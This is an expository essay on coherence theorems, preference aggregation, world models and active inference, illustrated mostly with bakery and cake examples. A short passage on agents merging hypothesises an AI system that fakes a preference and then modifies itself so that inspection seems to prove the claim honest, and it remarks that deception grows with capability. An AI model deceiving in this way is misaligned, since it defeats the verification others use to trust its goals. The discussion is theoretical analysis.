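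The conclusion may be weaker than it looks, because unless we limit what a utility function can depend on, every agent trivially maximizes a utility function that rewards exactly what it does. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has used this kind of point to argue that coherence arguments don't show that advanced AI will be goal-directed. Grace (2021) disagrees in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. But claiming a force is more modest than claiming a theorem, since a force could be strong in a trading firm and negligible in a cell.

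Restricting what the agent can value makes the conclusion less trivial. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (Wentworth, 2024) considers a fully predictable world and an agent whose values depend only on the state at some final time. For example, suppose Maya can end the year with either a shop or a new car, whichever town she starts in. She always chooses the shop if she starts in one town and the car if she starts in another. No utility function over year-end outcomes makes both choices strictly best. But if she has no preference between the shop and the car, she hasn't lost anything she wanted.

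The premise linking the axioms to losses is the one that people usually call a theorem. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023, posted as EJT), the philosopher Elliott Thornley examines the theorems cited for it. Dominated strategies don't appear in the von Neumann-Morgenstern or Savage theorems. Dutch book arguments show that someone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but they place no constraints on preferences. The complete class theorem connects undominated policies with expected utility, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Money pumps are arguments that rest on substantive assumptions, and Thornley thinks one of those assumptions is probably false.

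### Incomplete preferences

An agent can have incomplete preferences even if it always ends up choosing something. It can lack a preference between two options because it is *indifferent* or because it has a *preferential gap*, and completeness allows only indifference. If Maya is indifferent between two envelopes of ten £1 coins, adding a coin to one makes her prefer it. If she has a preferential gap, a small bonus may not create a preference. She might have no preference between a shop in her home village and a partnership in the city, and still have none when someone adds £100 to the shop. No utility function fits this, because the two original options would need equal utility, and the extra £100 would then make her prefer the shop.

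Ruth Chang, another philosopher, suggested a money pump for such preferences. Suppose Maya has the village shop with a £5,000 grant. Someone offers to swap it for the city partnership, and since she doesn't prefer the shop, she might accept. They then offer to swap the partnership for the village shop without the grant, and she might accept that too. She would have lost £5,000 for nothing.

However, her preferences don't force her to accept both swaps. She could follow the rule of never choosing an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. Having given up the shop with the grant, she would refuse the shop without it and keep the partnership. Thornley argues that this rule blocks every money pump for completeness without making Maya act against her preferences. To make her do so, the rule would have to forbid some option B, because she had turned down a better option A, and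 leave her with an option C that she likes even less than B. By transitivity, C would also be worse than A. She would then have given up A to reach a point where every option was worse, which someone who knew the offers in advance and could plan ahead wouldn't have done.

This seriously weakens the coherence argument, because Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms assume that preferences are complete. It doesn't show that capable agents will have preferential gaps. But the rule requires memory and foresight, so incomplete preferences seem safer for a strong agent than for a weak one. That is roughly the opposite of what people expected from the coherence argument.

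### A committee with vetoes

*Why Not Subagents?* summarizes Wentworth's earlier claim that we can view any system that has incomplete preferences and can't be exploited as a committee of utility-maximizing subagents, each with a veto. Suppose Maya runs a market stall, and one part of her wants to live near home while another wants a career. Their utilities are as follows.

| Option | Home part | Career part |
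|---|---|---|
| Market stall | 8 | 4 |
| City partnership | 7 | 9 |
| Village shop | 12 | 3 |

The committee makes a swap only if it leaves neither part worse off. It would accept a better stall, but the home part vetoes the partnership and the career part vetoes the shop. If Maya had started with the partnership, she would have kept that instead. Wentworth made the same argument about a market of traders who each maximize utility. The market can't be exploited, but what it ends up with depends on its starting point, so it isn't a utility maximizer itself. This would be a problem for a scale-free theory based on expected utility, because its central law would apply to the members but not to the committee.

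*Why Not Subagents?* discusses a reply from Nate Soares, who argued that the members would sign contracts. Suppose that exactly one of the two offers will arrive next week, each with probability ½. Under the veto rule, Maya keeps the stall, which is worth 8 to the home part and 4 to the career part. If the two parts agree now to accept whichever offer comes, the home part expects ½ × 7 + ½ × 12 = 9.5 and the career part expects ½ × 9 + ½ × 3 = 6. Both gain, so both should sign. Maya then responds to the offers like a single agent with utility 12 for the stall, 16 for the partnership and 15 for the shop.

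If the village shop were only 10% likely, the home part would refuse this contract, but both parts would still gain by agreeing to accept the shop whenever it comes up and the partnership in a randomly chosen 30% of cases. If contracts like these are generally available, agents with incomplete preferences should tend to complete those preferences.

In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley objected that the post considers only a short-sighted veto rule. Suppose anyone who takes the partnership on Monday can swap it on Tuesday for the stall with a year's free rent. The short-sighted committee refuses the partnership and never gets the free rent. But a home part that looked a day ahead wouldn't veto it, and Maya would get the free rent while keeping her preferential gaps. So this loss doesn't show that she needs complete preferences.

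Contracts can also fail. They take time to negotiate, and someone has to enforce them. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller each privately know what a good is worth to them, no voluntary arrangement can in general capture every gain from trade without an outside subsidy. Two departments of Maya's company could well be in this position. The contract argument is therefore strongest for composite agents whose parts know each other well and can easily commit to agreements.

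### AIXI as the limiting case

The most capable expected utility maximizer that anyone has defined precisely is probably AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. It is easiest to understand through the measure of intelligence that he later developed with Shane Legg:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is a policy, and μ ranges over every environment that a computer program could simulate. V(π, μ) is the policy's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. An agent that does well in many simple environments therefore scores higher than one that does well only in a few complicated ones.

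AIXI is the policy with the highest possible score. In effect, it treats every program as a hypothesis about its world, starts with more confidence in shorter programs, and rules out programs that don't match its observations. If only a 10-bit program and a 14-bit program are left, the shorter one gets 16 times the weight of the longer one, or a probability of about 94%. AIXI then considers every plan and takes the first action of the one with the highest expected reward.

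No computer can run AIXI, because no general method can determine what every program will eventually output. Joel Veness and colleagues built a rough approximation that learned tic-tac-toe and a simplified Pac-Man, so the idea has some use for weaker agents. But the definition of the ideal depends on the choice of programming language, which affects how long each program is. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that an unlucky choice can make AIXI behave very badly, for example by convincing it that any attempt to explore would be disastrous.

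AIXI also stands outside its world. It receives observations and rewards and sends out actions, but it thinks somewhere the environment can't reach. Maya thinks with a brain that gets tired and that a falling shelf could injure. Her company tries to predict a bread market that includes its own decisions and rivals who are trying to predict them. AIXI can't represent such a situation properly, because all its hypotheses are computable and AIXI isn't, so none of them describes a world that contains AIXI. This situation is the normal case for a scale-free theory, since nearly every agent in a nesting of agents is part of a larger one and has neighbours about as complicated as itself.

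A smaller agent that uses only computable hypotheses has a related problem. A complete model of the world would have to include the agent and everything it is thinking, so the agent's hypotheses will usually all be false. Bayesian learning can then go badly wrong. Suppose half of all Saturdays are busy, but a forecaster considers only two hypotheses, that 25% are busy and that 75% are. Each busy Saturday triples the odds in favour of 75%, and each slow one divides them by three. After 100 Saturdays, there could easily be ten more of one kind than the other, which would give odds of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1, for a false hypothesis. Later the forecaster may become equally sure of the other one. In a dispute with Ngo, Cole Wyeth has defended AIXI as a standard for agents, but it does not accurately describe Maya or her company.

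### General agents contain world models

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) starts from success at tasks, which is easier to measure than consistency of preferences. The environment has a finite number of states. Each action leads to a next state with fixed probabilities, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent always sees which state it is in, has at least two actions, and doesn't act at random.

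The agent accepts goals from outside. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as "reach the oven, then light it", or a choice between several sequences. A goal's *depth* is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent has a *failure rate* of at most δ if, for every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. This is a kind of bound on *regret*, the amount by which an agent falls short of the best policy.

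Let P be the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. Richens and colleagues prove that someone who only sees which actions the agent chooses for different goals can work out an estimate P̂ with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

A *world model* here is a set of such estimates for every action and state. The proof works by having the agent choose between goals. Suppose a bakery robot has to light an oven whose igniter works with probability 0.7. The robot can choose to press a green button and then have the igniter work at most k times in ten tries, or to press a red button and then have it work more than k times. Since the robot can always get back to the unlit oven for another try, its chance of achieving either goal depends only on the igniter.

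| k | Chance of at most k | Chance of more than k | Best button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Red |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Red |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Green |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Green |

A perfect robot switches from red to green at k = 7, so we can infer that the igniter works about 70% of the time. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 can choose the worse button whenever that button's chance of success is at least half that of the better one. It might therefore switch at 6, 7 or 8, which still narrows down the igniter's probability of working. With more tries, the proportion of successes varies less, so the switching point gives a more precise estimate. Ten tries correspond to a goal depth of 21. The theorem guarantees the following maximum errors for the igniter.

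| Goal depth | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| 201 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 2,001 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Even an agent with a tenth of the best possible success rate must encode an accurate model if it maintains that rate on very long goals. Rare events are an exception. If an action causes a fire with probability 0.001, the error at depth 201 with no failures is guaranteed only to be below about 0.003. That is three times the probability, so a capable agent could be badly wrong about how often fires happen.

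The questions in this proof look artificial because they nearly ask the robot for the probability outright. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that simpler questions are enough. Suppose the robot must choose between the igniter working three times in a row and it failing on a single try, and then between four successes in a row and a single failure. A perfect robot chooses the three successes (0.34 against 0.30) but not the four (0.24 against 0.30). These two choices place the igniter's probability of working between 0.68 and 0.72.

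Cifuentes also extends the result to agents that act at random, provided the failure rate is below ½. At ½, the robot could toss a coin between the two buttons every time and reveal nothing. The theorem also holds when the agent can't fully see its environment. The goals refer to the true state of the world, so the agent can achieve one without noticing. Because there is no deadline, after the first choice it can do as well as possible by moving at random. Cifuentes warns that the result might fail if slow success counted for less.

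### Short-sighted agents and what "contain" means

Richens and colleagues prove that nothing similar holds for agents whose goals concern only the next step. If a robot picks the left igniter over the right one, at best we learn that the left one works at least as often. The robot's choice would be equally good whether both work 1% of the time or 99% of the time. A beta cell that only responds to the current level of blood sugar may be like this, in which case its success gives us no reason to think it has a model of the body.

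Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's good regulator theorem of 1970 is famous for the claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it, which would include simple ones like this. Richens and colleagues object that the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, the best regulator follows a deterministic policy. That policy could take the same action in every state, in which case it would hardly be a model of the system.

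The theorem shows that an agent with longer goals "contains" a world model in the sense that its choices determine the probabilities. It doesn't show that the agent stores those probabilities in one place or uses them to plan. The term "world model" is also used loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people apply it to learned simulators and video generators, and that even a policy can count as implicitly containing a world model.

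Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents that had learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. Yet with goals of depth 50, the average error of the recovered model fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. This suggests that the method can work even when agents fail completely at some goals. The method used only the agents' choices, but the agents already had a learned model and planned with it, so the result isn't evidence that agents without an explicit model develop one.

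The theorem treats the agent as a black box, so it applies equally well at every level of composition. If Maya's company could reliably carry out long plans of every kind in a suitable environment, its policy would encode an accurate model of that environment, even if no employee knew more than a small part of it. But the theorem doesn't describe how the company's model depends on what its employees know, which a law relating parts to wholes would have to explain.

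It also reveals nothing about what an agent wants. Richens and colleagues have to know the agent's goal to work out a model of the environment, whereas MacDermott and colleagues needed such a model to work out a mouse's goal. *Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency*, an essay whose author calls it highly speculative, tries to derive a goal from competence. Fixed rules of thumb may be enough in a narrow domain, but a system that does well in any unfamiliar environment has to develop new rules and needs some standard for judging them. The essay identifies this standard with the system's utility function. But the bakery robot gets a new standard with every request, and it could perfectly pursue whatever goal it receives without having any lasting goal of its own.

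## Can a group of utility maximizers be one utility maximizer?

A committee whose members can veto each other's proposals may not maximize any utility function, but its members can often gain by signing contracts until the committee does maximize one. If this is true of groups in general, expected utility maximization could be the law that a scale-free theory needs, since it would hold for a group whenever it holds for the members. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved what form the group's utility function would then have to take.

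### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem has four assumptions:

- Each member's preferences between lotteries satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms.
- The group's preferences between lotteries satisfy them too.
- The members and the group agree on the probability of every outcome.
- *Pareto*: if every member considers X at least as good as Y, then so does the group, and if some member also prefers X to Y, then the group prefers X.

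It follows that the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, with positive weights:

U_group = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

*Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains the proof by working out how good it is for a group of two people, Alice and Bob, if Alice gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry. In the example, both like bananas best and coconuts least, and each gives a banana utility 1 and a coconut utility 0. Alice gives an apple utility 0.6, and Bob gives a strawberry utility 0.8. For the group, a banana each has utility 1 and a coconut each has utility 0.

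If Alice gets an apple and Bob gets a coconut, Alice would be just as happy with a 60% chance of a banana and a 40% chance of a coconut. Bob gets a coconut either way, so by the Pareto condition the group is indifferent too. So if the group gives utility w to a banana for Alice and a coconut for Bob, it gives 0.6w to an apple for Alice and a coconut for Bob. Similarly, if it gives utility v to a coconut for Alice and a banana for Bob, it gives 0.8v to a coconut for Alice and a strawberry for Bob.

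Now compare two lotteries, each decided by a fair coin.

| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Together | Apple for Alice, strawberry for Bob | Coconuts for both |
| Separately | Apple for Alice, coconut for Bob | Coconut for Alice, strawberry for Bob |

Alice has a 50% chance of an apple in both lotteries, and Bob has a 50% chance of a strawberry in both. Neither of them cares which lottery they face, so the group doesn't either. If x is the utility we are looking for, then ½x + ½ × 0 = ½ × 0.6w + ½ × 0.8v. So x = 0.6w + 0.8v, a weighted sum of Alice's utility and Bob's.

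Anyone who cares about equality should object to this comparison. The "together" lottery gives both of them something they like or both of them coconuts, while the "separately" lottery always gives exactly one of them a coconut. Under the Pareto condition, the group can't care about this difference unless Alice or Bob does. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk mention philosophers who accept the condition for outcomes that are certain but reject it for lotteries, and others who reject the independence axiom.

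Harsanyi originally assumed only that the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, which allows some weights to be zero or negative. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) uses this weaker version because a group might want to do the opposite of what a sociopath wants when everyone else is indifferent. Real companies presumably satisfy the Pareto condition only roughly, but *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that small violations still lead to something close to a weighted sum. That result still assumes that the group maximizes expected utility, which is the most important assumption here.

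Harsanyi didn't determine how to weight each member's utility. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) adds further axioms, including one that requires the group to treat its members alike. The resulting rule adds utilities on a scale where each member's worst option has utility 0 and their best has utility 1, so the group's preference between two options can depend on which other options are included. In one example from the paper, four children get 1,001 toys under plan X and 1,000 under plan Y, while a fifth child dies under X and is cured under Y. If only these two plans are included, X wins by 4 to 1. If the scale also covers conceivable plans under which one of the other four dies, an extra toy adds almost no utility, and Y wins by nearly 5 to 4.

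*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to an AI system that serves everybody. It argues that even people who dislike adding up utilities should accept it, because any other rule can make the system choose an option that is worse for everyone than some alternative. But this argument assumes that the system satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. An example with ten cakes shows that a system that violates them can still avoid plans that are worse for everyone.

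### Ten cakes

Ngo thinks Harsanyi's theorem leaves a group with too few possibilities. Suppose Alice and Bob have ten cakes to share, and each one's utility is the number of cakes they get. If Alice's weight is 0.6 and Bob's is 0.4, moving a cake from Bob to Alice always adds 0.2 to the weighted sum of their utilities, so Alice gets all ten. If the weights are equal, every division is equally good, and the slightest incentive could move all the cakes from one to the other.

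The mathematician John Nash proposed a different rule in 1950, the *Nash bargaining solution*. For each option, the group calculates how much each member gains compared with having no agreement and multiplies these gains together. It then picks the option with the highest product. If Alice and Bob get no cakes without an agreement, they should take five each.

| Cakes for Alice and Bob | Sum with weights 0.6 and 0.4 | Sum with equal weights | Nash product |
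|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 6.0 | 5 | 0 |
| 7 and 3 | 5.4 | 5 | 21 |
| 5 and 5 | 5.0 | 5 | 25 |
| 0 and 10 | 4.0 | 5 | 0 |

However, as Peitler and Schlag point out, we can't interpret the Nash solution as what a group with von Neumann-Morgenstern preferences likes best. Suppose Alice and Bob toss a coin for all ten cakes. Each expects five, so the product of their expected utilities is 25, but the product is 0 once either has won. The group therefore prefers the toss to both of its possible results. A utility maximizer can't have this preference, because the expected utility of a toss is the average of the utilities of its results.

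### Is the cake example fair?

In the comments on Ngo's proposal, one reader objected that Alice and Bob don't behave like agents whose utility is linear in cakes. Such agents would trade a certain number of cakes for a 50% chance of slightly more than twice as many. Suppose that each week one of them, chosen at random with equal odds, is cheaper to supply. Their budget buys 12 cakes for that person or 10 for the other. If they split the budget evenly, each expects ½ × 6 + ½ × 5 = 5.5 cakes. If they spend it all on whoever is cheaper to supply, each expects ½ × 12 = 6. Maximizing the equally weighted sum of their utilities therefore means spending it all on that person, and both of them should agree to this in advance.

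The reader added that maximizing a weighted sum of utilities usually does mean dividing the cakes when people have diminishing returns. For example, if each person's utility is the square root of the number of cakes they get, giving two people five each produces a total of 4.47, while giving all ten to one person produces 3.16.

Another reader made a more general argument. A plan is on the *Pareto frontier* if no other plan is better for one member without being worse for another. Two AI systems that want to merge should choose a plan on the frontier, because otherwise they could find one that at least one of them likes better and neither likes less. Every plan on the frontier maximizes some weighted sum of their utilities, so the merged system will be a utility maximizer, although the two may first have to toss a coin to decide which utility maximizer it will be.

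Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, proves the claim about weighted sums. We can plot each plan as a point, with Alice's expected utility on one axis and Bob's on the other. The group can choose between any two plans by tossing a fair or biased coin, so the points fill a convex region. At any point on the frontier, we can draw a straight line that touches the region without cutting through it, and the slope of this line gives the weights.

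With the ten cakes, the frontier is a straight line from all ten for Alice to all ten for Bob. Equal weights make every point on this line equally good, so five each is no better than any other split. Critch suggests changing the utilities very slightly so that the frontier curves. If each additional cake is worth slightly less than the one before, five each is the best split under equal weights.

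The Nash solution is also on the frontier, so in any single problem it maximizes some weighted sum, but the weights change from problem to problem. For the ordinary cakes, the weights were equal. If each cake for Bob instead uses up the ingredients for two of Alice's, the Nash solution gives Alice five cakes and Bob two and a half, which maximizes a weighted sum only if Bob's utility counts twice as much as Alice's. Agents who apply the Nash solution to each problem as it comes up therefore generally won't become a single utility maximizer, though they may if they can agree on a plan for every situation at once.

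### Mergers that agents can build

Ngo agreed with the point about linear utility, but replied that such deals quickly break down when bargaining is even slightly less than ideal. He thinks this may show that expected utility theory is missing something fundamental.

One problem is that participants can gain by lying. If Alice and Bob agree to maximize the sum of their utilities and Bob claims that each cake is worth 2 to him, he gets all ten. A procedure is *incentive-compatible* if each participant does best by following it honestly, and adding up reported utilities fails this test. Putting everyone's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 would prevent this simple exaggeration, but Alice could still pretend to hate a compromise in order to get her favourite option. Critch considers incentive compatibility one of the harder open problems for his own approach, in which Alice might, for instance,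 exaggerate how well she would do without an agreement.

Another problem is that whoever loses a coin toss for ten cakes gains nothing by keeping the deal, and so may renege. The temptation is greater when a compromise is worthless, as in an example that readers of Garrabrant's work discussed. One AI system wants at least 60% of the accessible universe to become paperclips, and another wants at least 60% to become staples. An even split fails both, so they have to toss a coin, and the loser then has to let the winner have the universe.

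Outsiders can also manipulate the deal. Suppose Alice and Bob spend their joint budget on whoever is cheaper to feed. An ally of Alice could offer the pair cheap pies on condition that Alice eats them, and Bob's money would then go towards feeding Alice.

Ngo replies to the Pareto argument that agents can usually build a merged agent only out of the agents they already have. In a married couple, for example, each spouse makes some of the decisions. If they can't always talk first, their decisions will sometimes clash, so they aren't on the Pareto frontier. They could reach it by making one spouse a dictator who takes both utility functions into account. But once in power, the dictator has no incentive to keep caring about the other spouse's utility. So each spouse prefers to keep some power, even though this is sometimes inefficient. Ngo thinks countries accept the inefficiencies of democracy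 for the same reason.

A reader suggested that AI systems could escape this problem by proving to each other what programs they run. Both sides would watch a successor being built to run the same program as the original, which would then hand over its resources and shut down. Ngo answered that this helps only if the program contains an explicit utility function. If the program is a neural network that nobody can interpret, watching it being built reveals little about its goals.

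A system could cheat even if its utility function is explicit. It could claim to get very angry without cake, then change itself to make this true. The construction would then seem to prove that the claim was honest all along. The reader suggested looking at how each system was trained, since a superintelligent system could probably work out what the other one originally wanted. Ngo found this very unclear, because agents get better at deceiving as they get better at detecting deception.

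Ngo does think that groups with simple, explicit goals merge more easily. Companies often merge, and they come close to having an explicit utility function in shareholder value. Spain's royal families could unite their countries by marriage because the royals' interests stood in for their countries' much messier ones. If agents get better at verifying each other's goals and enforcing agreements as they become more capable, groups of them should increasingly resemble utility maximizers. But the forty managers of Maya's company can't inspect one another's goals, so Harsanyi's theorem may be a poor guide to how the company behaves.

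### Garrabrant's case against independence

The theorem assumes that a rational group obeys the independence axiom. Garrabrant rejects this assumption because it prevents groups from being fair. In his example, Alice and Bob are a married couple deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, but Bob might get a job in California that he would like much more. The following utilities fit the story.

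| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Bob | 1 | 6 | 20 |

If Atlanta and Boston are the only options, the products of their utilities are 5 and 18, so the couple prefers Boston. Suppose instead that Bob has an 80% chance of getting the job, in which case they will move to California, and they need to choose a fallback in case he doesn't get it. If the fallback is Atlanta, Alice's expected utility is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.4 and Bob's is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 1 = 16.2, and the product is about 55. If the fallback is Boston, their expected utilities are 3 and 17.2, and the product is about 52. So they choose Atlanta. Bob does so well if he gets the job that it seems fair for Alice to get her way if he doesn't.

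This violates independence, because mixing the same chance of California into both options reverses the couple's preference. Garrabrant calls agents who choose in this way *geometrically rational*. Such an agent has one or more utility functions, with weights that add up to 1, and ranks lotteries by a weighted geometric average of their expected utilities:

G(L) = E_L[U₁]^w₁ × E_L[U₂]^w₂ × …

An expected utility maximizer is the special case with only one utility function. With equal weights, the formula ranks options just as the Nash product does. Multiplying all of Bob's utilities by ten doesn't change the ranking, so the couple doesn't need to compare Bob's units with Alice's. But the zero point matters, since adding 10 to each of Alice's utilities makes Boston the better fallback. In Nash's bargaining problem, the outcome without an agreement is a natural zero, but it isn't obvious what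 the zero should be for a marriage or a mind.

Garrabrant argues that the couple could not be exploited by someone who, after the job falls through, offers to let them switch from Atlanta to Boston for a penny. They would seem to prefer the switch, but he says they would refuse it and keep to the plan they made, or would have made if they had thought about it beforehand, because it was fair across all the possibilities, including the one where Bob went to California. *On The Independence Axiom* argues more generally that agents can drop the axiom without becoming irrational or exploitable.

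But this agreement has the same commitment problem as the coin toss. Geometric rationality makes the agreement fairer, but it doesn't make Bob keep it. Once the job has fallen through, he has a strong reason to ask to discuss Boston again.

One of Garrabrant's readers argued that the couple could still be a utility maximizer if its utility function took into account whether Bob got the offer. Moving to Atlanta after losing the job would then be a different outcome from moving to Atlanta when there was never a job. This works, but it again saves the theory by letting utility depend on more things. It also makes how much the couple likes Atlanta depend on a job Bob never got.

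Another reader argued that the couple has a decision rule, not preferences. In this reader's view, Harsanyi had shown what rational group preferences look like, and people shouldn't use the word for a compromise, even one that might have practical advantages. Garrabrant asked whether the reader thought that Bob has preferences and the couple doesn't, and if so, why. The question matters for a scale-free theory. Garrabrant thinks that one person can also sensibly treat their own conflicting preferences this way, and if he is right, denying preferences to the couple would mean denying them to Bob.

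### Members who disagree about the facts

Harsanyi also assumed that everyone agrees on the probabilities, but Maya and head office disagree about Saturday. The theorem fails when members' probabilities differ. The economist Philippe Mongin showed that such a group generally can't satisfy both the Pareto condition and the axioms for expected utility with subjective probabilities.

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives an example in which a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each has utility 30 for the whole cake, 20 for half and 0 for none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. They could tell the robot to split the cake, which gives each a utility of 20. Or they could tell it to give Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. Each then expects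 a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer the second policy, which is effectively a bet on the colour.

A robot that maximizes a sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities with fixed weights can't carry out this plan. If Alice's weight is between ⅓ and ⅔, the robot splits the cake whatever its colour. If her weight is above ⅔, Alice gets all of it, and if it is below ⅓, Bob does. At exactly ⅓ or ⅔, the robot is indifferent between two of these options, but no way of breaking the tie gives both Alice and Bob an expected 27.

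Critch and Russell prove what the robot has to do instead. After making some observations, a Pareto optimal policy chooses the action that maximizes

w₁ · P₁(observations) · E₁[U₁] + w₂ · P₂(observations) · E₂[U₂]

P₁(observations) is the probability that Alice originally gave to what the robot has observed, given what the robot did. E₁[U₁] is Alice's expected utility according to her updated beliefs. Bob's terms work the same way. So the robot uses each person's own beliefs to decide what is good for that person, and it gives more weight to whoever predicted better.

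Suppose Alice and Bob start a bakery, each with a weight of 0.5. Alice gives it a 0.9 probability of making a profit in its first year, and Bob gives it 0.3. If it makes a profit, their weights become 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, or 0.75 and 0.25 after rescaling to add up to 1. If it doesn't, their weights become 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, or 0.125 and 0.875 after rescaling. Both should welcome this arrangement in advance, because each expects to gain influence from it.

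This is the same arithmetic as Bayes' rule, and the proof uses the resemblance by constructing an imaginary problem. In it, a hidden coin decides whether Alice or Bob is right about how the world works, and the right person's utility function is also the one to maximize. The robot's policy is optimal for this problem, so as it learns who is probably right about the world, it also shifts towards that person's goals. If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, they always give the same probability to what happens, so the weights never change and the result is Harsanyi's weighted sum.

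Critch remarks that a person who worked like this might feel they were answering a moral question by observing the world. The result is awkward for a scale-free theory because new evidence changes both what the group believes and what it wants, while Alice and Bob each change only their beliefs. One could still call the group an expected utility maximizer, but only by giving it beliefs about an imaginary coin.

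The result assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Bob has inspected the ovens and Alice hasn't, she should want to learn from him, and perhaps give him some of her influence in exchange for his information. The result also requires honest reports. A member can lose nearly all their influence after one bad prediction, and anyone who gives probability zero to something that happens loses all of it permanently. Critch and Russell suggest that contracts could become more attractive if people made the bets explicit, provided they would still honour a contract after losing its bets. Despite these limits, Ngo takes the result as evidence that agents who bargain over how to decide would end up with something like a prediction market.

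### Three judges

The robot never has to form its own belief about the cake. But to predict a company or a court by taking the intentional stance, we need to ascribe beliefs to it, and those beliefs can be inconsistent even when each member's beliefs are consistent. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit studied this problem, which is known as the *discursive dilemma*. Suppose a flour supplier sues Maya's company. By law, the company must pay if and only if it had a valid contract and broke it. Three judges vote.

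| | Was there a valid contract? | Did the company break its terms? | Must it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's answers are consistent, but the majority verdicts are that there was a valid contract, that the company broke it, and that the company doesn't have to pay. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No rule can give complete and consistent answers for every possible combination of consistent judges' answers if it treats all judges alike and settles every question in the same way, using only the judges' answers to that question.

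The judges could report probabilities and average them. If each judge is certain, the averages for the three questions are ⅔, ⅔ and ⅓, which don't contradict each other. But other ways of combining probabilities, such as logarithmic pooling, can give different results. The court still has to reach a verdict, and the company pays if the judges derive that verdict from votes on the contract and the breach, but not if they vote only on the verdict.

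## Active inference: goals as predictions

Expected utility theory separates an agent's beliefs from its goals. New evidence should change the beliefs but not the goals, which is why the robot that served Alice and Bob fits the theory awkwardly. Active inference represents both with probability distributions. A goal is a prediction that the agent acts to make true, rather than giving it up, when the evidence goes against it. If agents contain only predictions, a law relating parts to wholes would only have to explain how predictions combine.

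### Predictive coding

According to *predictive coding*, also called predictive processing, the brain constantly predicts its upcoming sensory input, and the signals that travel inwards mainly carry the errors in these predictions. In an older view of perception, signals from the eyes pass through successive layers of the brain, which turn them into more and more abstract descriptions. Kulveit told Filan that neuroscientists now find predictive coding fairly uncontroversial.

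Suppose Maya expects her oven to be at 200 degrees and the thermometer reads 210. If she trusts both equally, the estimate with the smallest total squared error is 205. If she trusts the thermometer more, her estimate moves closer to 210. She reduces the error here by changing her estimate, but she could also turn the oven down. Active inference adds the more controversial claim that the brain uses the same machinery to update beliefs and to act. In Kulveit's example, someone predicts that they will soon be holding a cup of tea. The brain infers which muscle positions would make this true, and the muscles move to match.

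Filan objected that when a belief doesn't match the world, we should change the belief, but when a desire doesn't match the world, we try to change the world. The theory handles this by making some predictions almost immune to evidence. For example, evolution fixed a prediction of normal body temperature, so someone who is getting cold doesn't just learn to expect it. From experience, they also learn to predict that they will be wearing a sweater outdoors, and this prediction then works like a goal. The literature calls the built-in predictions "fixed priors", a name Kulveit thinks is unfortunate. He said that without something like them, the system would mostly try to make its surroundings more predictable.

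### Variational free energy

To make this precise, let s be the hidden state of the world and o what the agent observes. The agent starts with a prior belief P(s) and knows how likely each observation is in each state, P(o | s). Together these make up its *generative model*. After observing o, it picks a new belief Q(s) with the lowest possible *variational free energy*:

F = D(Q(s) ‖ P(s)) − E_Q[ln P(o | s)]

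The first term, called *complexity*, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new belief and the prior. The average in the second term, called *accuracy*, measures how well the new belief explains the observation. So the agent should explain what it saw without changing its belief more than necessary.

Suppose Maya is 80% sure that her yeast is alive. Dough with live yeast rises within an hour 90% of the time, and dough with dead yeast looks risen 10% of the time. After an hour, her dough is flat.

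| New belief that the yeast is alive | Complexity | Accuracy | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (no change) | 0 | −1.86 | 1.86 |
| 31% | 0.57 | −0.78 | 1.35 |
| 0% | 1.61 | −0.11 | 1.71 |

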